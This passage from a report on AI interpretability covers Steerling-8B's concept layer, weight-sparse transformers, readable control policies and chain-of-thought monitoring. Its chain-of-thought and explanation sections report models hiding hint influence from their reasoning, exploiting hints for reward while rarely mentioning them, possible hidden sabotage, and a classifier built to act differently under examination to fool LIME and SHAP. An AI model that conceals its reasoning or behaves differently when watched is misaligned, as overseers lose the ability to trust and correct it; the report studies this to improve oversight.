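Madsen and colleagues say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling, and that Steerling's base model scores within about 10% of their average. That is right (51.6 against 57.8), and the base model scores higher than two of them. The instruction-tuned version does worse, with an average 26% below the others' 45.4. The base and instruction-tuned comparisons use partly different benchmarks, but on the four they share, instruction tuning raised Steerling's average by about 1 point and that of LLaDA, also a diffusion model, by about 11.

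This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in training data, age and compute, and Steerling's training had problems. Late in the main run, the schedule masked so many tokens that its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training with a better mixture raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 14% to 44%. An ordinary model with the same history might have scored as badly, or several points higher. The comparison therefore shows that a model with a concept layer can perform respectably for its compute budget, but not that the layer doesn't reduce accuracy.

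One smaller experiment does isolate one part of the design, the remainder. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. The model's loss ended well above that of the version with the remainder. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation from four options, its accuracy leveled off at about 31%, against 36% with the remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder cut the lead over guessing by nearly half. The team kept the remainder for this reason.

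Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the experiment's result, because Steerling was trained mostly with the remainder and partly without it, whereas the experimental model never had it. Perhaps a model needs the remainder more during training than afterwards. Still, the only controlled test of a real bottleneck found a clear loss of capability, even though that bottleneck allowed three unnamed concepts for every named one.

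Labeling the text also takes a small amount of compute. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter labeling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, at the usual rate of two operations per parameter per token. That is between 2% and 3% of Steerling's training compute, and other models could reuse the labels.

### How much of Steerling people can read

Madsen and colleagues describe their kind of interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The 32 layers that compute h are as opaque as those of any other language model. The guarantee therefore covers only Steerling's last step, which people can understand only as far as the concepts have meaningful names.

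The measure that the team calls *concept contribution* is easy to misread on this point. For each predicted token, it takes the absolute sizes of the three terms in the score and computes the share that comes from concepts:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The concept contribution averages 0.876 for Steerling's base model and 0.893 for the instruction-tuned version, but the numerator includes unnamed concepts. In the invented "ballot" example, the named concepts contribute 2.0, the unnamed ones 5.0 and the remainder 1.0. The concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, which almost matches the base model's average, yet named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. A figure of 0.88 therefore does not mean that people can read 88% of a prediction. Researchers can try to name the unnamed concepts after training,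 but that is again an after-the-fact explanation.

A concept's name may also leave out some of the information it carries. A variable called "sports", for example, may also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is the same concept leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in image models. To limit it, Madsen and colleagues mainly rely on feeding the correct labels to the output step for part of the training, in place of the model's own estimates. In a small experiment, phasing this out early left the capability scores unchanged, but a rating of how well the concepts matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7. Two models can therefore score equally well on capability benchmarks even if one model's concepts match their names much less closely.

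In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the author objects that training on concept labels is an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The author argues that such training could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The objection fails for the last step, because the effect of each concept on the score follows from arithmetic. It is stronger for the earlier layers, which may already have determined the token by the time the concept layer divides h into labeled parts. A test on the model after its main training run suggests that the earlier layers did not compute with the directions that the concept layer uses. When the team added a concept's direction to the internal state in these layers, which should have pushed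 the text towards that concept, the quality of the text dropped noticeably. Roughly a third of the concepts, generally less common ones, never became active at any strength.

After the team trained the model specifically to respond to such pushes, its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale of 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. The earlier version had scored 1.16 when the prompt simply named the concept.

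The objection also applies to the finding that interpretability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues track four measures, all of which improved with compute in the small models. Two of them, the accuracy of concept detection and the separation of named from unnamed concepts, are training objectives, and a third, concept contribution, is directly influenced by one. Larger models are usually better at what they are trained to do, so improvement on these three is weak evidence that people would understand the model better.

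The fourth measure is more informative because the main training did not reward it directly. A language model rates how well the tokens that a concept promotes match the concept's name, and Steerling scores 3.77 out of 5. However, the same language model wrote the original tags, and the later training for steering rewarded something very similar. The measure also doesn't test for leakage, since a concept can promote all the right words and still carry hidden information.

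The results were also mixed at 8 billion parameters. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55, while two fits to the small models had predicted 2.16 and 0.62. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

Steerling can also trace an output to the prompt and to training texts, but with weaker guarantees. To trace it to the prompt, the method measures how the score changes as a token's internal representation moves in small steps from a mask to the real token. A diffusion model is trained on masked tokens throughout, so the mask is a meaningful starting point, which it would not be in a left-to-right model. But the model is not trained on the blends between the mask and the token. To trace the output to training texts, the system retrieves passages similar to it, and the team says that similarity does not show influence.

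Rudin treats the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models, as a reason to expect a simple one among them. Madsen and colleagues see it as a danger, because equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same output. They therefore fix the list of concepts before training, so that every training run produces explanations in the same vocabulary. This works for the named concepts to the extent that they keep their meanings, but nothing fixes the meanings of the unnamed ones, which outnumber them three to one.

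### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's project starts from a different diagnosis. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations, so even a correct label for one neuron explains little. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections. (A transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.)

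They trained small models of this type on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The model starts with all its connections and gradually loses most of them, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one idea over many neurons.

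The researchers wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the result is easier to understand. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

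One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In Python, 'hello' needs a single mark at the end and "hello" a double one. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind.
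2. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions) uses the detector's signal to find the opening mark, skips the text in between, and copies the value that records the kind.
3. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it. The circuit still works when the researchers disable the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task without it. No part of Steerling can be read in this way.

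Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This suggests that the circuit could miss nesting in a long list, where the same few brackets produce a lower average. When the researchers made the lists longer, the model began to close nested lists wrongly, as did ordinary models of similar capability. The readable model let people predict this mistake before they had seen it, which is much of what an overseer would want from interpretability.

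Across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Matching the loss makes this a fair comparison of readability, but it leaves out the extra compute the sparse model needs to reach that loss. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability.

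Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On one widely used chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other units, and the fast units can't process scattered weights efficiently. The researchers expect better software and training methods to help somewhat, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because such chips would have to route each weight individually.

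The method also involves a trade-off between capability and readability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the predictions and made the circuits smaller, so the trade-off can shift. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains an unsolved problem.

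The evidence for readability is limited too. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Only the quotation-mark circuit was completely straightforward to interpret. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, so they may well do other things elsewhere. Freezing the unused components at their average is also a lenient test. A stricter test would replace each value with any other that the explanation treats as equivalent, and the circuits only partly pass it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

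A follow-up study gives an idea of how large those parts are. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method in which a language model writes a short account of when a particular weight matters, and the account is then checked on new text. This is harder than explaining a circuit for one task, because the account has to hold for all the text the model was trained on. The method found valid accounts for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones, so sparsity clearly helps. But at least 65% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation, even though these models are tiny and consist almost entirely of weights that were useful enough to be kept during training. A better automated method might explain some of them.

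Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, but they suggest two other uses. One is to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer, and to study only a narrow but important behavior such as deception. In a first trial, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The sparse model here is used to explain another model, so the explanation may again be unfaithful to the model it describes.

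### The distance to frontier models

Both projects are far below the frontier in scale. Training Steerling-8B took about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 130 times Steerling's total. The instruction-tuned Steerling scores 44.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and the leading models had passed 90% by 2025.

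The sparse models are even smaller. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in the largest sparse models that have stayed interpretable. If the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty also applied at GPT-3's scale, training a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training methods have improved since 2020, so the number could be lower, but a company would still be spending as much as it takes to train a frontier model to match one several generations old.

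Steerling's approach has a much better chance of reaching the frontier. With the present library, the concept layer is about 4% of the model at 8 billion parameters and would be under 1% of a frontier model. The share may not fall that far, because a frontier model might need a larger library, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Training is the more serious uncertainty. Frontier models go through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards results on long problems, while Steerling's training stopped at supervised examples of good answers. Even this gentler stage nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Nothing in the training favors keeping a concept's meaning stable unless the developers continue to supply labels. They would also need labels for reasoning and actions that their library does not yet describe, since it was built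 mostly from the topics of documents.

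## Can systems that act over many steps be made interpretable?

A risk model computes a score and stops, whereas a robot, self-driving car or software agent acts, observes what has changed and acts again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Researchers call the rule that picks each action a policy. Most modern policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Attempts to make policies interpretable have gone furthest in small control problems, where a decision tree or short program can replace the network.

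### Copying a neural controller into a decision tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then have a tree copy it. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

1. A neural network learns the task.
2. The network performs the task while the algorithm records each situation and the network's action.
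3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. The tree performs the task. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached, so the algorithm adds these to the records, along with the action the network would have taken there.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the algorithm keeps the best tree.

The weight of a situation s is

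$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s,a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. In the video game Pong, almost any move will do while the ball is flying away from the paddle, so the weight is small. Just before the ball arrives, a wrong move loses the point, so the weight is large. The smallest tree that played Pong perfectly had 769 nodes with this weighting and 7,967 without it.

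The Pong tree won all 21 points, as the network did. A tree with three nodes, meaning a single yes/no question, was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189 but needed 9,757 nodes. Anyone can trace which tests led to one of its actions, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through such deep trees unaided, and so does not count them as interpretable.

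Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because software can prove how they will behave. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes returned every ball in 50 test games. A solver then checked all the permitted starting positions and found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it. The researchers added one node to handle that case, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof needed exact equations for how the ball and paddle move, which the researchers did not have even for the real Atari game.

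### Policies as short programs

A policy can also be a few lines of code. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated race car and then searched for a program that acted like it. They restricted the search to programs that switch between versions of a formula engineers have long used:

$$\text{action} = c_1 \times \text{error} + c_2 \times \text{sum of recent errors} + c_3 \times \text{change in error}$$

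The resulting program for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. The target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The error is the distance from that target, and the constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

The program was 13% slower than the network on an easy track (1:02 against 0:54 per lap) and 45% slower on a harder one (2:39 against 1:50). On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. The readable policy looked slower but safer.

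In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program did better on new tracks because it drove more slowly, not because it was a program. They trained new networks with a reward that gave less weight to speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easy track, 76% could also finish one of the new tracks and 69% the other. All four that learned the harder track finished both of its new tracks, with faster laps than the program. However, only 17 of the 45 networks learned to complete the track they were trained on. More cautious driving therefore explains much of the program's advantage, though perhaps not all of it.

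Language models can now write such programs. In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues had a language model write a controller in Python and revise it based on the resulting game. One Pong controller steered the paddle to where the ball was and kept arriving late. The revised version aimed at where the ball would be five time steps later, which raised the score from −8 to +18. Across six Atari games, these controllers beat a standard neural policy on three and lost on three, although the neural policy was trained on far more gameplay. The scores are the best single games from each run, which favors controllers with erratic results.

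### Where readable controllers fall behind

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten neural controllers into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows six of the results. The numbers of variables come from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025).

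| Task | Variables describing the situation | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Walking robot | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees perform about as well as the networks on the four tasks with few variables and lose about half the reward on the other two. The spacecraft result makes the tree look better than it is, because the network it was compared with performed poorly. On the half-cheetah task, the 2018 tree reached 96% of its network's reward, while the newer tree reached 56%. The newer tree scored higher than the old one, but the network it copied had improved much more. The newer tree was also smaller, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, matching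 one network does not guarantee that a tree will match a better one.

A tree can often have far fewer than 1,024 leaves. In a second version of the spacecraft task, Ringer and Tokic cut one down to 32 leaves, and it still scored 206. A score of 200 counts as solving the task, and the network scored 262. But the trees' scores were erratic, and a larger one with 121 leaves scored only 137.

Kohler and colleagues tested about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. On classic problems such as the pole, these policies almost always matched the expert networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables in this version, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, so a longer search might have found a better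 one.

The number of variables was also the best predictor of how readable the good policies were. This is partly because Kohler and colleagues measured readability by a program's length and running time, and a formula that uses 180 inputs is longer than one that uses four. Ringer and Tokic measured it by counting leaves. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which writes factory schedules as programs, also defers tests with human readers. How well people understand any of these policies is therefore largely a guess.

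All the trees in these comparisons come from CART, the older algorithm that rarely finds a near-best tree on tabular data. A better search might find smaller or more successful trees, so the results may overstate how much performance drops when a system has to be readable.

There is also a theorem, which Rudin co-wrote. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that for a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, some decision tree is an optimal policy and has a depth of order

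$$\log k + 2^d$$

Doubling the number of obstacles barely deepens the tree. But the second term is 4 in a flat maze and 131,072 in a space with 17 dimensions, one for each of the half-cheetah's variables. The theorem gives only an upper limit on depth, so a much shallower tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for problems with many variables. Each test in the tree may also combine all the variables in a weighted sum, and Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

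The successes share other features besides a small number of variables. Each variable means something, because a simulator or another program has already turned the screen into positions and speeds. The right action usually depends on the present situation rather than a long plan. Ahmed and colleagues say that their method suits such problems, and that tasks requiring more foresight may need a model that predicts what will happen. The simulator also lets researchers try thousands of candidates and discard the failures.

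### Driving

These conditions mostly don't hold on public roads, but engineers can still choose how much of a system to make readable. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) compares the main designs. A modular system divides the work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. For example, the perception module might detect a cyclist twelve meters ahead, the prediction module might show the cyclist's path crossing the car's lane, and the planning module might output a decision to brake. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. The idea dates from 1989, when a network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using an image of 30 by 32 pixels.

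The modular design is interpretable only where one module passes its output to the next. After a crash, investigators can find out whether the perception stage failed to detect the cyclist or the planner failed to respond to a correct detection. If perception failed, they still have to explain an opaque image network. This is less than a rule list offers, but it narrows the search considerably, and Kapse considers it a main advantage.

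The readable reports can also reduce performance. An object detector typically passes on a box and a label, so the planner receives a cyclist's location but not the fact that the cyclist is looking over one shoulder. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness when their list of concepts is incomplete. Errors also spread, since the planner will plan to drive on if the perception stage wrongly reports a green light. An end-to-end network can use anything in the image, but engineers often cannot find the cause of its mistakes.

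Nobody has settled which design is safer. Kapse reports a lack of direct comparisons between the two and of standard benchmarks that would make such comparisons fair. Kapse's tool for choosing between designs at least partly matched the builders' choices in seven of ten existing systems, but this doesn't show whether those choices were safe.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that the opaque design, end-to-end learning, is nevertheless displacing modular systems as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. It expects mainly supervised systems in the near future, in which a person watches the road and can take over. It also says that robotaxis with many sensors perform strongly inside tightly defined areas. Comparing the accident rates of supervised systems and robotaxis would reveal little about interpretability, because they differ in their sensors, their routes and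 whether a human is ready to take over.

Hybrid designs are meant to keep some stages of a largely learned system readable. These stages help explain a car's behavior only if the readable quantities affect how it drives. A screen that shows detected pedestrians does not explain the car's driving if the driving network does not use those detections. If engineers train all the stages together, the readable quantities may also carry hidden information, as the concepts in jointly trained image models did.

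### The chain of thought

Agents built on language models are far too large for a decision tree or a short program to copy, but most write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought became common because it improves results. It wasn't designed as an interpretable model, but it is in a language people can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reasoning a model writes out can be part of its computation. In a transformer, the computation for each token passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most about 60 dependent steps before it has to write something. For longer calculations, the text serves as working memory, like the written lines in a long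 multiplication. An after-the-fact explanation doesn't serve this purpose because the answer already exists.

The same mechanism explains why the text can be incomplete, since a model does not have to write out reasoning that fits within its layers. For example, adopting an answer because the user seems to favor it may take very few steps. Korbak and colleagues also grant that a model could use words with private meanings, although training on human writing makes ordinary meanings the default.

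Researchers can insert errors into a model's chain of thought to test whether the text affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this and checks whether the rest of the reasoning follows the errors. If the text contains "17 × 6 = 112" and the model still ends with the result for 102, the written line did not determine the answer. The study finds that models sometimes reach answers without relying on the text, and that how much they rely on it depends on the task's difficulty.

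### How often the text leaves out what mattered

The best-known test of completeness is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic. The researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently had an effect, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If 40 answers out of 100 switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

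That was the actual rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer chain is not a sign of a more faithful one. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers improved faithfulness a little, then stopped helping. When such training taught models to exploit the hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

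Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that gave the user's own opinion (53.9%).

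These rates are less exact than the decimals suggest. Three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and on hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. The gap between the best and worst models is too large for this disagreement to explain, but smaller differences may not be real.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

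Korbak and colleagues object that such tests use simple questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything down. A low rate then shows that models sometimes omit an influence they don't need to write down, but not that they could hide a long calculation they do need to write down. This is a good reply if the aim is to catch an agent planning something elaborate, such as sabotage. It helps much less with decisions like bail, where a small influence, such as a defendant's neighborhood, could change the result without anyone noticing. Unlike a chain of thought, the three-line rule list from Broward County excludes that possibility.

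Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictory answers, such as when a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and gives reasons each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) experimentally changes the input and also finds decisions whose chain of thought omits important parts of the reasoning.

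For some tasks, a model can translate a question into a program, which is then run to produce the answer. This design ensures that the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. But the translation remains opaque, and Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that no one can put into symbols.

### What readable reasoning costs

Reasoning text takes time and computing power to produce, so developers have a reason to shorten it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shortening it by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with less text. Another language model then rated the text from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. Afterwards, the researchers trained the same model further to write reasoning that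 reveals more about its answer.

| Questions | Rating before shortening | Rating after | Loss won back | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

On the science questions, for example, recovering just over half of the lost readability meant giving up a fifth of the savings. The extra training did not reduce accuracy on the exam or mathematics questions. Here, interpretability requires longer text rather than worse answers, and the increase looks modest. But the rating measures whether the text is a complete and clear argument for the answer, so a model could get full marks even if it picked the answer because of a hint.

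Developers could have to give up more to keep models interpretable if they find better designs that do not reason in words. Researchers are experimenting with models that pass long chains of internal numbers from step to step without turning them into text. Korbak and colleagues warn that these models would lose the advantage of readable reasoning, but they do not estimate how much a developer would give up by avoiding them. They also warn that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make the text a worse guide to how it reaches its decisions.

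They advise developers to measure how well people and software can monitor the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They think a small loss of readability might be worth accepting if directly supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps and writes 200 words of reasoning at each. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read the resulting million words. If another model summarizes them, the summary is an after-the-fact explanation and may be unfaithful too.

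Omissions add up as well. Suppose that 50 of the agent's decisions each depend on something like a hint, and that each of these influences has an 89.9% chance of appearing in the text, the best rate in Young's study. On average, about five would be left out. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all 50 appear is about 0.5%.

Even a complete and readable record might not be enough, because how a system behaves over time also depends on how the world responds. The 31-node Pong tree was small enough to read, but finding the starting positions from which it loses took a solver. Ahmed and colleagues report a similar surprise with a simulated humanoid whose controller multiplies readable quantities by fixed weights. It collected a reward of 473, mostly for staying upright, but in a typical run the humanoid ended up 44 centimeters behind where it had started.

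For Pong, a solver could combine the tree with the equations of the game and check every case. No such equations exist for an agent that sends emails, edits software and deals with people. Some narrower guarantees are still possible, because software outside the model can enforce a condition at every step, as it does for the cutting current in Yee and colleagues' surgical robot. A company could likewise block an agent's payments above a set limit until a person approves them, but this would not explain why the agent tried to make them.

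## Do explanations of frontier models avoid the faults found in criminal justice?

Developers already leave frontier models as they are and explain them afterwards with separate tools. Rudin advises against this practice for high-stakes decisions. Whether that advice applies to frontier models depends on whether the newer methods share the faults that made earlier explanations fail.

### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

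Rudin's main objection to such explanations is that a perfectly faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation offered alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, either in its answers or in how it reaches them.

Anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs to find where they differ, but a defendant who receives only the explanation cannot. A difference in how the models reach their answers is harder to find, because it can exist even when every output matches.

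The argument applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. An answer to a narrower question can be exactly right without making the model redundant. For example, an auditor with a copy of a credit model might establish that it never uses the applicant's postcode. That would be true and useful, but a bank couldn't decide who gets a loan from that fact alone. The argument therefore allows partial explanations, as long as someone can check them.

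### ProPublica's regression

Rudin's main example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. Because the formula was secret, the reporters fitted a regression that related each defendant's score to race, age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

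Rudin treats this regression as an unfaithful explanation of COMPAS. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A regression with the wrong functional form can then give race a role it does not have in the formula.

Suppose, for example, that a formula gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else. Half of group A are 20 years old and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, but the average score is 5 in group A and 2 in group B. A regression that assumes the score changes steadily with age cannot attribute this gap to age, so it attributes all three points to group membership, even though the formula uses only age. ProPublica's regression was less crude because it sorted people into three age bands, but the same kind of error can arise within a band or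 from the count of prior offenses.

ProPublica instead wanted to know how the scores affected Black and white defendants, and its article said that race was not among the questions COMPAS asks. Rudin's objection does not apply to ProPublica's best-known finding, which needed no regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of the white defendants. If a court detains someone because of a mistaken score, that person is harmed whether or not the formula includes race.

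So the regression is reasonable evidence about who received high scores, but poor evidence about why they received them. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have avoided much of the dispute.

### Older methods that failed simple tests

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because the maps tend to pick out edges whatever the class. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't notice that the map for a wrong class would look just as convincing.

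LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining predictions from tabular data, alter a person's record many times and observe how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records do not resemble real people's records, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. With the COMPAS data, they built a classifier that relied only on race for real defendants but switched to an irrelevant input when it detected an artificial record. The explanations attributed its predictions mostly to the irrelevant input.

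The experiment shows that a model that behaves differently when examined can mislead a method that only observes outputs. No one suggests that COMPAS was built to deceive in this way, but the problem has since appeared in frontier models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The newer methods examine the model's internals. A language model represents its intermediate results at each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers rarely mean anything individually. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many neurons.

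A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, describe the standard version:

1. Researchers run the finished model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one point in the network.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry is a feature.
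3. A decoder gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

   where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes large total activity, which keeps most features at zero.
5. People, or another language model, look at the passages where a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

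Steerling-8B's developers chose its named concepts before training, but with this tool the features are named last. Madsen and colleagues object that such tools explain a model that wasn't trained to be explainable, and that a feature may help reconstruct the model's activations without being a unit the model computes with.

Researchers test the reconstruction by replacing x with x̂ while the model is running and measuring how much worse its predictions become. In an early large test, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, and the model's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Users would not see these worse predictions, because the original model keeps running and the autoencoder only describes it. The increase in loss measures how much the description leaves out, which in this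 case was equivalent to what GPT-4 gained from the other 90% of its compute.

The effect can be much worse when researchers replace more of the activations. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested autoencoders on a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell only slightly when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the activations for the image alone, but it fell close to chance when they replaced those for the text as well, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The same autoencoders had done fairly well on a standard fidelity score, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, a baseline that almost any reconstruction beats.

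### How fidelity scores can mislead

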